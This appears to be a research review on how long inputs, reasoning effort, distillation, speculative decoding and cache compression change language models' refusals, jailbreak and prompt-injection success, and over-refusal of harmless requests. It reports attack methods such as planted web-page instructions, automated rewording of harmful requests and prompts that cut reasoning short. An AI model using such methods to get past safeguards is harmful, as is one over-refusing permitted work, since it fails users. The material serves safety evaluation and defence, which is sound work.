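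GPT-oss-120b was about equally safe whether the harmful passages were near the start, middle or end of the document. The distance between them mattered more. In 16,000-token inputs, the model scored 79% when the passages were adjacent and 58% when they were scattered. Even at 1,000 tokens, the scores were 92% and 77%. For GPT-oss-20b, separating the passages made almost no difference on average, so a test that always keeps the harmful material together could overstate one model's safety and give an accurate result for another.

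A simpler task suggests that length also weakens recognition of harm. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the list grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. The same models flagged too many sentences when they saw them one at a time, so a general reluctance to call sentences harmful does not explain what they missed in long lists. They also recognized explicit abuse more consistently than implied abuse. "Implied" here means a single sentence with a veiled meaning, which is easier to detect than an aim that emerges only from several distant passages.

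Such an aim is also hard to detect for a guardrail that reads a document in pieces, which Chen and colleagues proposed as a remedy for diluted harmful text. Only 54% of the 300 sets checked contained a passage with any sign of danger, so a guardrail that examined each passage separately would have had nothing to detect in the other 46%.

### Length and reasoning effort together

Most experiments vary either length or speed, but Fu and colleagues varied input length and reasoning effort together, using GPT-oss-120b. The table gives safety scores for inferred aims, averaged over the three versions.

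| Reasoning effort | 0 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 60 |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 51 |
| High | 92% | 63% | 29 |

Medium and high effort score within one point of each other on short prompts, so a tester who used only those would conclude that the two settings are equally safe. At 64,000 tokens, their scores differ by 23 points. Short prompts also understate the gain from moving from low to medium effort, which is 19 points on short prompts and 28 on long ones.

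Testing length and effort separately would not have predicted the worst result, a score of 12% with low effort at 64,000 tokens. Suppose a tester had measured low and high effort on short prompts, but only high effort at 64,000 tokens. If low effort lowered the score by the same 20 points at both lengths, the predicted score would be 43%. If it divided the odds of a safe answer by the same factor at both lengths, the predicted score would be about 28%. Each score is based on 300 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. For this model, at least, a developer has to test low effort on long prompts directly.

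Customers also have good reason to choose this combination. Reading a long contract or codebase already takes time, so someone who wants quick answers about it might lower the effort setting.

Low effort may be so harmful here because the model has to work out what the passages imply and then judge whether to help before it answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model has a limited amount of reasoning to divide between these tasks. In support of this, low effort was most damaging for the four-passage version, and additional effort helped the more demanding versions most.

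The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b points the same way. The researchers classified its answers to inferred aims at 16,000 tokens.

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning (characters) | Safe answer | Harmful answer, danger not recognized | Harmful answer with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

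Most of the improvement came from cases where the model would otherwise have missed the danger. Raising the effort from low to medium increased the amount of reasoning about sixfold and gained 53 points, while raising it from medium to high doubled the reasoning and gained another 16. A model's written reasoning is only indirect evidence of why it acted, so other effects of longer reasoning may have contributed.

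Even at high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b gave a fully harmful answer 37% of the time when the input was 64,000 tokens long, although high effort had nearly solved the problem in Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests. Both models in the new experiment are open models from one family, so it is uncertain whether the interaction is equally strong in other models. A 64,000-token input also fills only about 6% of a million-token window.

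### How the scoring rule affects the result

For this score, an answer counts as unsafe only if the judge gives it a 5, for fulfilling the harmful request without any deviation. A 4 means the answer contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil what the user wanted. In one published example, GPT-oss-20b at medium effort described an attack on a server step by step and added warnings about responsible use. The judge gave this answer a 4, so it counts as safe.

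This strict rule keeps vague or irrelevant answers from counting as successful attacks, but the 63% of answers counted as safe may not all be refusals. Some of the benefit of higher effort may come from added warnings that lower an answer's score from 5 to 4 but leave much of the harmful content in place. The published averages do not separate such answers from refusals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also uses a five-point scale but sets a lower threshold, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful, including partial compliance with caveats. The two scales define their levels differently, so their scores are not interchangeable. Lowering Fu and colleagues' threshold to 3 or 4 would either reduce their safety scores or leave them unchanged. Publishing how many answers received each score would let readers apply their own threshold.

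The judge may also be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an automated judge had marked 6,642 answers to jailbreak attempts as harmful, but the human raters who checked them agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%). Many of these answers came from attacks that retry until the judge reports a success, so the sample probably contains more false positives than a single attempt per request would produce. The study also found that four other judges were, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip on these adversarial answers.

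Fu and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, against two other models, and each pair gave identical scores more than 96% of the time. The judges received only the original request and the answer, so the long document could not directly affect their scoring. All three models may still make the same mistakes, so their agreement cannot replace human ratings. A constant bias would affect the individual scores more than the difference between scores for short and long inputs, but the bias may vary if long inputs also change the style of the answers.

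### What a safer model costs its users

Extra safety training helped a model handle requests whose aims it had to infer, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that other researchers had trained for safety. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

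| Version | Safety, explicit aims | Safety, inferred aims | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 training | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| With SafePath training | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |

Both trained versions block every attack with an explicit aim, but STAR-1 still allows 45% of the attacks with inferred aims. SafePath is clearly the better of the two, since it blocks many more of these and over-refuses only slightly more often. But a product that refuses two in five harmless requests of this kind would be hard to sell, and a developer who tuned a model until it passed a test of explicit requests might end up with most of that over-refusal and a model still vulnerable to attacks with inferred aims.

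Adding an instruction to the system prompt required much less compute. It told the model to consider, before answering, whether the combined information could be harmful. Averaged over the three lengths, safety on inferred aims rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. With four passages and 64,000 tokens, the instruction still raised GPT-oss-20b's score from 40% to 95% and GPT-4.1's from 13% to 67%. Attention dilution evidently did not make this single instruction ineffective at that length, though it might at a million tokens.

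The researchers tested the instruction on 100 harmless but sensitive questions at three input lengths. With the instruction, the share of complete refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 3.3% to 1.7% for GPT-4.1. These figures combine all three lengths, so the refusal rate could be higher on long documents, where a harmless report on crime or medicine may contain many passages that together look suspicious.

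## Experiments that reduce the reasoning or shrink the model

Low reasoning effort made GPT-oss-120b much less safe on long documents, but this result covers only one model and one kind of task. Experiments that reduce reasoning have produced conflicting results, partly because they use different attacks. Developers can also make answers faster by offering a smaller or retrained model. Training reasoning models for skill or brevity often weakens their refusals, and results are more consistent across these experiments.

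### OpenAI's attacks on its first reasoning models

Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning. They attacked the models with many-shot prompts, 35 known jailbreaks, instructions hidden in web pages, human attackers, and an automated attacker that read each reply and tried again up to 25 times. They also tried "soft tokens", artificial inputs that someone with access to the weights can tune mathematically.

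More reasoning helped most when the correct behaviour was unambiguous. In one test, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to write "COMPROMISED". As reasoning increased, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. More reasoning also helped against soft-token attacks in nearly all the arithmetic tasks, although no ordinary customer could mount such an attack.

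For harmful requests, the result depended on whether the attacker could reword them. When the researchers applied the known jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests, the models' score on the worst tenth of their answers rose almost steadily with more reasoning. The automated attacker, which could rewrite a request freely, succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often did this by removing any sign of bad intent and asking for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the models' policies, since a model may be right to answer the reworded question. More reasoning cannot help in cases where the policy permits the answer.

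Forty people attacked o1-preview without knowing which reasoning level it was using. They found 20 working prompts at each of five levels, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
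| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning made attacks take more work but did not prevent them. The percentages may exaggerate the benefit, because every prompt tried at the lowest reasoning level had already worked at a higher one, while every prompt tried at the highest level came from a lower one.

More reasoning did not always help either. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers describe some of these long responses as unproductive loops, though difficult cases may also take longer. They also found a prompt that made the models reason less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An attacker may therefore be able to reduce a model's reasoning whatever setting the developer chose, although a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning.

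### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested whether these benefits extend to 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, the system made it give a final answer. If the model stopped early, the system added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

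The results for final answers alone agreed with OpenAI's. As the budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt to resisting about 80%. Harmful requests were again the exception, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% of them at every budget.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for forbidden content in the reasoning itself. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points across the models. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. If each token carries a risk of at least p, whatever came before it, the probability of at least one leak in L tokens is at least

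1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each token carries a minimum 0.01% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is at least about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. This assumes that the minimum risk stays constant, which might not hold for a model that recognizes the danger early.

The harm from such a leak depends on the attack. A password or a weapons recipe in visible reasoning is a leak even if the model refuses in its final answer, whereas an injected command that the model merely discusses does no harm unless it affects the outcome. Hiding the reasoning is also not enough if the model can call tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this, Wu and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning's robustness to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models only wrote the calls as text, so real agents may behave differently.

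### What could reconcile the results

Reasoning can also weaken refusal directly. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), turning reasoning on made Qwen3 models of every tested size answer harmful questions more often.

Extra reasoning may mainly help a model apply a rule it already has, which would explain most of these findings. Wu and colleagues' injection prompts told the model not to follow other instructions in the data, so the model could check its answer against that rule. Whether a general account of a past crime counts as help with a new one is a matter of judgement, and a model with more time may find a reason to answer as easily as a reason to refuse.

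The effect of extra reasoning probably also depends on how the model was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. This could explain why, in *Safety Paradox* (2026), more reasoning protected OpenAI's GPT models against one jailbreak but protected several other leading models inconsistently or made them more vulnerable. The attacker's access also matters. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that higher reasoning effort gave GPT-oss no extra protection when the attacker could influence the reasoning itself.

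### What a lower setting actually changes

Reasoning settings control the amount of reasoning only loosely, so a tester needs to record how much the model did. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when prompted to reason for 256, and 735 when prompted to reason for 1,024. Turning reasoning off may not eliminate it either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same model wrote an average of 4,062 tokens in no-thinking mode, compared with 11,394 in thinking mode.

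The effort level can also affect whether a model reasons at all. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on forced choices with its default thinking configuration. The model never reasoned at the two lowest effort levels, and reasoned on only 21.8% of prompts at the highest. A safety test comparing effort levels on similar prompts would therefore mostly compare answers produced without reasoning.

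Experiments that vary reasoning while keeping the model's weights fixed may still change more than the amount of reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that thinking switches and effort levels can also alter the prompt template or system prompt, whereas a cap on reasoning tokens changes only the length of the reasoning. Caps therefore give cleaner evidence about the effect of reasoning, but customers use switches and effort levels.

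### Refusals with the weights held fixed

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured both jailbreaks and over-refusal. They ran four open models with and without thinking on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly difficult jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. Each model answered every prompt 32 times in each mode, and the researchers used a vote of four classifiers to identify refusals.

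The majority outcome was the same with thinking on and off for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Where thinking changed the outcome, it mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. The percentages in the table are for normal use with thinking on.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Usual effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
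| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | answers more of both |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | answers more of both |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | answers more of both |
| GPT-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% | refuses more of both |

Fu and colleagues also found GPT-oss-20b safer at higher reasoning effort. The last row suggests that part of such a gain may be general caution, which cannot be detected by testing only harmful prompts. Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and forced it to continue past its natural end. Longer reasoning tended to make the first three models more compliant, but forcing them to continue changed little.

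To find out why thinking had so little effect, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the first reasoning token. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%). The written reasoning often looked more deliberate than it was. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

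Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning about refusals mostly continues a decision that is already visible at the start. Their evidence supports this well for the four models they tested, which have at most about 20 billion parameters, but high predictability is unsurprising when prompts are obviously harmful or obviously safe. In Fu and colleagues' experiment with long documents, by contrast, the model had to connect several passages before it could recognize the harm. Cutting the reasoning could therefore have little effect on safety for plain requests but be dangerous when the model must infer a request's purpose.

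In other comparisons of Qwen3 models, thinking improved safety in some cases and reduced it in others. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives Qwen3-8B a safety score of 75.6% without thinking and 52.0% with it. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made the smallest and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models riskier but the medium-sized ones safer. The studies used different prompts and judges, so a developer cannot assume that a result for one model size applies to another.

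### Prompt injection and physical tasks

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) used a trained attacker model against agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model. Higher reasoning effort made prompt injection only slightly less successful.

| Reasoning effort | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

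Raising reasoning effort from low to high lowered the attacker's single-attempt success rate by less than two percentage points, while allowing ten attempts raised the success rate by at least 26 points. The effect of higher effort varied by task. On GitHub tasks, single attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at low. On the Slack tasks of a second benchmark, high effort cut the single-attempt rate from 63.1% to 51.4%, but an attacker allowed ten attempts still succeeded 91.4% of the time. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each setting, so an attacker trained specifically for one setting might do better against it.

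By contrast, *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that turning on thinking in Qwen-Flash raised the success rate of one type of injection from 33% to 66% in banking tasks and from 27% to 44% in travel tasks. According to the paper, this happened because thinking made the model better at carrying out the injected goal but no better at recognizing it as an attack.

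In robot planning, the effect of thinking on safety varied by model. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gained 37.4 points in safety with thinking on. The feasibility of its plans also rose by 47.8 points, so much of the safety gain may come from greater competence. Two Qwen3 models lost 4.9 and 12.5 points in safety with thinking, but their thinking and non-thinking versions may have different weights.

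When a model has to act in real time, reasoning can cause harm by taking too long, whereas for a text request the delay only makes the user wait. *RT-Safe* (2026) ran eight models on simulated routes at their default reasoning effort and at a higher one. At the higher effort, task success rose only from 94.1% to 94.8%, but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. Most of the increase is probably because the surroundings keep changing while the model reasons. Serving the same reasoning faster might avoid the extra collisions.

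### Distilled and compressed models against their originals

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name of a distilled model can be misleading. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) explains that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B began as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. The student can be compared with its starting model to see what the training changed, or with its teacher to see whether a customer who switches to the smaller product keeps the same protection.

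*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were trained by distillation, fine-tuning on written reasoning, or reinforcement learning.

| Training method and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation: safety score on adversarial prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning: toxicity under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% |
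| Reinforcement learning: toxicity under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning: ordinary ethical questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuning: private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 82.7% |

The fine-tuned models became more toxic but also refused far more harmless questions, so they did not simply become more or less cautious. They also answered almost no factual questions about 2023 correctly, which suggests general damage and not only a loss of safety training. However, when the prompt contained examples that encouraged disclosure, the fine-tuned models leaked private data slightly less often than the originals (88% compared with 97%).

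These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new weights, because the retrained models also reason before they answer. A tester could separate the two effects by also running the retrained models with their reasoning suppressed. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found a safety loss, with a distilled R1 model falling short of the original safety performance in every test, and recommends further safety training after distillation.

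Developers can also retrain a model to reason more briefly, which changes both the weights and the amount of reasoning. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this often made models less safe, more prone to false statements or less reliable across languages, depending on the method. Their own method, which took safety into account during training, shortened the reasoning by 19.3% with a much smaller loss of trustworthiness.

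Reducing the precision of a model's weights can make it less safe when it reasons briefly. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which became safer as they reasoned longer. At 512 reasoning tokens, storing the weights in 4 bits lowered the share of safe answers from 40% to 10%, while 8-bit versions lost only 3 to 7 points. An 8-bit version with 2,048 reasoning tokens came within 1.4 points of the full-precision model with 1,024 tokens. Longer reasoning can therefore make up for a small loss of precision, but it uses some of the time that the lower precision saves.

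### Why refusals may not transfer with skill

Distillation trains a student model to match its teacher on the training prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a student that answers every harmful prompt but otherwise copies the teacher perfectly still matches it 99.9% of the time. Training on mathematics or code therefore does little to preserve the student's refusals, and changes that improve its performance on those subjects can weaken them. Kini and colleagues found that models whose output probabilities had moved further from the original model's often lost more trustworthiness.

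Distillation can erode a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this with an ordinary set of instructions, although both teachers and students had already received safety training. Standard benchmarks may not reveal such a loss. *UniComp* (2026), which compares several ways of compressing models, found that retained performance did not reliably predict retained safety, and that distillation preserved reliability less consistently than quantization did.

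Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data may not be enough to keep the student safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on safe refusals became easier to jailbreak. One proposed reason is that a refusal results from a policy or chain of reasoning that the student never sees, so the student learns how to word a refusal but not when to refuse. Teaching the reasoning as well helps only partly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) still found a safety gap between teachers and students, and a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student.

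Ri and colleagues' experiments suggest that the damage is also hard to repair. They applied nine safety methods, six of which retrain the model, to their four models, and no method reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal in any of them. One method, ThinkSafe, cut Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, which had made a different model safer in Fu and colleagues' tests, raised GPT-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%. A developer who adds safety training to a smaller model therefore has to test that model on both harmful and harmless prompts.

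## Experiments that speed up the same model: speculative decoding and cache compression

A company can also make a model faster without retraining it or shortening its reasoning. It can use speculative decoding, in which the target model checks a draft model's proposals, or it can compress the KV cache. Neither method changes the target model's weights, so customers may reasonably expect its refusals to stay the same. Experiments on open models support this expectation for speculative decoding with the strict acceptance rule. However, looser acceptance rules and compressed caches have removed a large share of some models' refusals, sometimes with little change in scores on the quality tests that engineers usually run.

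### Strict speculative decoding

The proof that strict acceptance preserves a model's output probabilities does not cover rounding errors or software bugs. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, looked for such problems in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The main experiment produced 16,783 samples from three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, with target models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. All runs used temperature zero, where a model always outputs its most probable token.

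Under the strict rule, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.7%) were byte-for-byte identical to what the target wrote on its own. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. A program that classified the safety of each answer gave a different result for only 10 of them. The three targets refused 79%, 97% and 98% of AdvBench requests, with and without speculative decoding.

Kadadekar then tried to make the draft model do harm by training it on 12,800 pairs of answers with the preference labels reversed. This cut the draft model's own refusal rate from 93% to 2%. The Llama target still wrote exactly the same text as with the ordinary draft model in all 4,006 samples. This is what the theory predicts, because at temperature zero the strict rule rejects every proposal except the target's own first choice. The perfect match is still slightly surprising, because rounding had changed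 9% of outputs in the main comparison. A fall in the share of accepted proposals would help confirm that the server was using the altered model.

Safety results can also stay nearly the same when the output text changes a lot. Switching to another 16-bit number format changed roughly half of the outputs, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 percentage points.

For each model pair, the main experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 8 points or more, so the matching refusal rates are modest evidence on their own. The identical texts are much stronger evidence. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama target with speculative decoding, and it refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests. But the same target was not run on its own, so we can't tell from this figure whether speculative decoding changed anything.

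Even a lossless method can create a security problem that tests of the model's answers alone would miss. Kadadekar cites work by Wei and colleagues, who used the timing of speculative decoding traffic to identify users' inputs and extract the contents of a data store at more than 25 tokens a second.

### What looser acceptance rules cost

Zhang and colleagues tested six lossy rules, each at several degrees of looseness. Their main experiments paired Qwen3 8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model and Llama 3.1 8B with a 1-billion-parameter draft model. They used 200 jailbreak prompts from four public datasets, 200 prompt injections, 164 programming problems and 200 school mathematics problems.

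To compare such different tests, they measured how much of the target's advantage over the draft each system kept:

retention = (system's score − draft's score) / (target's score − draft's score).

A retention of 100% means the system does as well as the target, and 0% means it does no better than the draft. For example, the target Qwen3 8B blocked 89.5% of the jailbreaks and its draft blocked 19.5%, a gap of 70 points. A system that blocks 74.2% keeps 54.7 of those 70 points, or 78%.

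The table converts average retention back into ordinary percentages. For jailbreaks and injections, lower is better.

| Result | Draft alone | Target alone | Strict rule | Lossy rules | Retention with lossy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, Qwen | 80.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% | 25.8% | 78% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, Llama | 89.5% | 8.5% | 15.9% | 34.3% | 68% |
| Injections that succeeded, Qwen | 97.0% | 18.0% | 24.7% | 41.7% | 70% |
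| Injections that succeeded, Llama | 94.0% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 76% |
| Mathematics problems solved, Qwen | 50.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% | 93% |
| Mathematics problems solved, Llama | 41.0% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 92% |

The strict rule should match the target model, but jailbreaks on Llama succeeded 7.4 percentage points more often with it, a difference of about 15 prompts. Rounding or inconsistent judging may be responsible. The strict rule is therefore a safer baseline for the lossy rules than the target alone. Compared with the strict rule, the lossy rules raised jailbreak success by 17 to 18 points and lowered mathematics scores by about 3 points.

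The lossy rules also added speed mostly on the attack prompts. For Qwen, they raised the average speedup on jailbreaks from 1.05 to 1.54 times, but on mathematics only from 1.81 to 1.82 times. This is probably because most of the draft model's tokens already match the target's on easy mathematics answers, so a looser rule can accept few additional tokens. On jailbreaks the tokens often differ, and much of the extra speed comes from accepting tokens that the target would have rejected.

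Individual rules differed widely. For Qwen, a rule that accepts any token from an allowed set retained only 57% on jailbreaks, as the theory would suggest. Another rule, MARS, accepts the target's second choice only when its score is close to that of the first. MARS retained 99% but made jailbreak answers just 1.13 times faster.

School mathematics probably understates how much lossy rules harm ordinary work. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* reports that an allowed-set rule lowered accuracy by 0.38 points on school problems and by 6.67 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target, Zhang and colleagues found that lossy rules retained 57% on jailbreaks and 50% on programming. Safety therefore does not always suffer more than skill, but a company that checks only easy tasks could miss both losses.

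The same analysis of lossy rules suggests that a better way to relax acceptance is to cap how far a token's probability can rise above the target model's. With this cap, performance on a programming test stayed at 75% to 76% at every setting, compared with 50% to 66% without it. The lenience factor also provides such a cap. The experiment did not measure refusals, but a cap should help there too.

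### Why the two studies disagree

The acceptance rules explain the difference better than temperature does. Kadadekar tested only temperature zero and warns against applying the result to higher settings, but Zhang and colleagues also used temperature zero in their main experiments and still found large losses.

Kadadekar also tested "typical acceptance", a nominally lossy rule that accepts a draft token if the target model gives it enough probability. At temperature zero, the target model puts all its probability on its first choice, so the rule becomes almost as strict as exact matching. Outcomes changed on only 2 to 4 of 953 prompts per model pair, in no consistent direction.

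At temperature zero, several of the rules in the other study still accept tokens the target would not have chosen. If a rule adds 0.2 to the acceptance probability, a draft token that has zero probability under the target is still accepted one time in five. MARS can accept the target's second choice at any temperature.

The two studies are therefore compatible. At temperature zero, strict acceptance had little or no effect on safety, while rules that admit tokens other than the target's first choice often weakened it. At higher temperatures, the main evidence that strict acceptance leaves safety unchanged is still the mathematical proof.

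### Why the first few tokens matter

Zhang and colleagues also measured the two factors in their theory: the shift in output probabilities and the effect of each token on the final result. The shift was largest in the first few tokens of an answer and grew as the rules became looser.

One experiment measured how much a token matters by having the target model finish the answer several times from each of its most probable candidates at a given position, then comparing the average scores. On jailbreaks and prompt injections, the choice of token mattered mainly at the beginning of the answer, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply. In mathematics and programming, the choice mattered more evenly throughout the answer, since a mistake at any step can spoil it.

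The proposed fix, SecureSD, applies the strict rule to the first few tokens and the lossy rule to the rest. For Qwen, applying the strict rule to only the first token raised average retention on jailbreaks by 27 points. Llama gained only 4 points when the strict rule covered one token but 32 when it covered four, with almost no loss of speed. Results on mathematics and programming changed little. Qwen's gain stayed between 24 and 27 points at temperatures from 0 to 1.

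Larger targets needed the repair too. These are the retention rates with and without it:

| Target and attack | Lossy rules | With SecureSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, jailbreaks | 73% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B, prompt injections | 65% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, jailbreaks | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt injections | 51% | 96% |

An attacker who knows about SecureSD could try to delay the harmful part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 200 injections that made the model repeat the original question first, while SecureSD checked the first 12 tokens strictly. SecureSD raised the share of failed attacks on Qwen from 41.5% to 60.5%, close to the target model's own 62.5%. They suggest that when an answer starts the way the target model would start it, the draft model's later proposals differ from the target's choices more often, and the system rejects more of them.

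This evidence is encouraging but covers only a short delay. It is unclear how well the repair would protect a model that reasons at length before answering, because its early tokens are part of the reasoning rather than the answer. In an agent session, the harmful tool call may also come thousands of tokens after the start.

Speculative decoding can also serve as a defence. *SafeSpec* (2026) adds a safety step to it, including a reflection stage that makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed. With ordinary speculative decoding, a Qwen3 32B target had an average attack success rate of 65%. The target could be equally vulnerable on its own, so this figure does not show that speculation weakened it.

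### Storing the cache less precisely

A model reads the whole KV cache to write each token, so a smaller cache saves time as well as memory. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a 4-bit cache held 1.63 times as many tokens as an 8-bit one in tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Each decoding step was 1.12 to 1.64 times faster when the chip served at least eight requests together.

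Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested what this compression does to refusals. They used eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts from five test sets. Their main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = requests the original model refuses but the compressed version answers / requests the original model refuses.

If the original model refuses 500 requests and the compressed one answers 75 of them, the flip rate is 15%. The flip rate doesn't count requests that only the compressed model refuses, so it doesn't measure the net fall in refusals. This matters at extreme settings such as a 2-bit cache, where Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%.

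In the most worrying result, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity rose only 3%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and engineers often use it to check whether compression has damaged a model. A 3% rise would suggest almost no damage.

No number of bits was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B failed at 6 bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8% at 4 bits, 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B's flip rate rose from 0.8% at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2 bits. A test at one precision therefore gives little assurance about the next lower one.

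The problem also appeared in ordinary serving software. vLLM offers two 8-bit cache formats that balance range and precision differently. The less precise format, fp8_e5m2, flipped 30.3% of Qwen's refusals, while fp8_e4m3 flipped 7.1%. A simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values flipped only 0.2%, so "8-bit" is too vague a description for a safety report.

Qwen's losses were probably part of a general failure. At 6 bits, its perplexity was 1,803 times the original, and it followed only 16.8% of ordinary formatting and wording instructions, down from 69.5%. Zhang also found that reasoning models built on Qwen2-family models can collapse under an 8-bit cache without an error message. The cause appears to be a constant offset in the first layer's keys. Keeping that layer in 16 bits restored performance, and a Llama model with the same reasoning training but without the offset did not collapse.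 The Qwen results show that a standard setting can destroy refusals, but Mistral is the better evidence that refusals can fail while the rest of the model seems to work.

Xu and colleagues found that adding 512 to 8,192 tokens of filler did not make the damage systematically worse, but even the longest filler is less than 1% of a million-token window. In conversations of several turns with a 4-bit cache, Qwen abandoned 75% of its original refusals under pressure from the user, while Mistral abandoned none.

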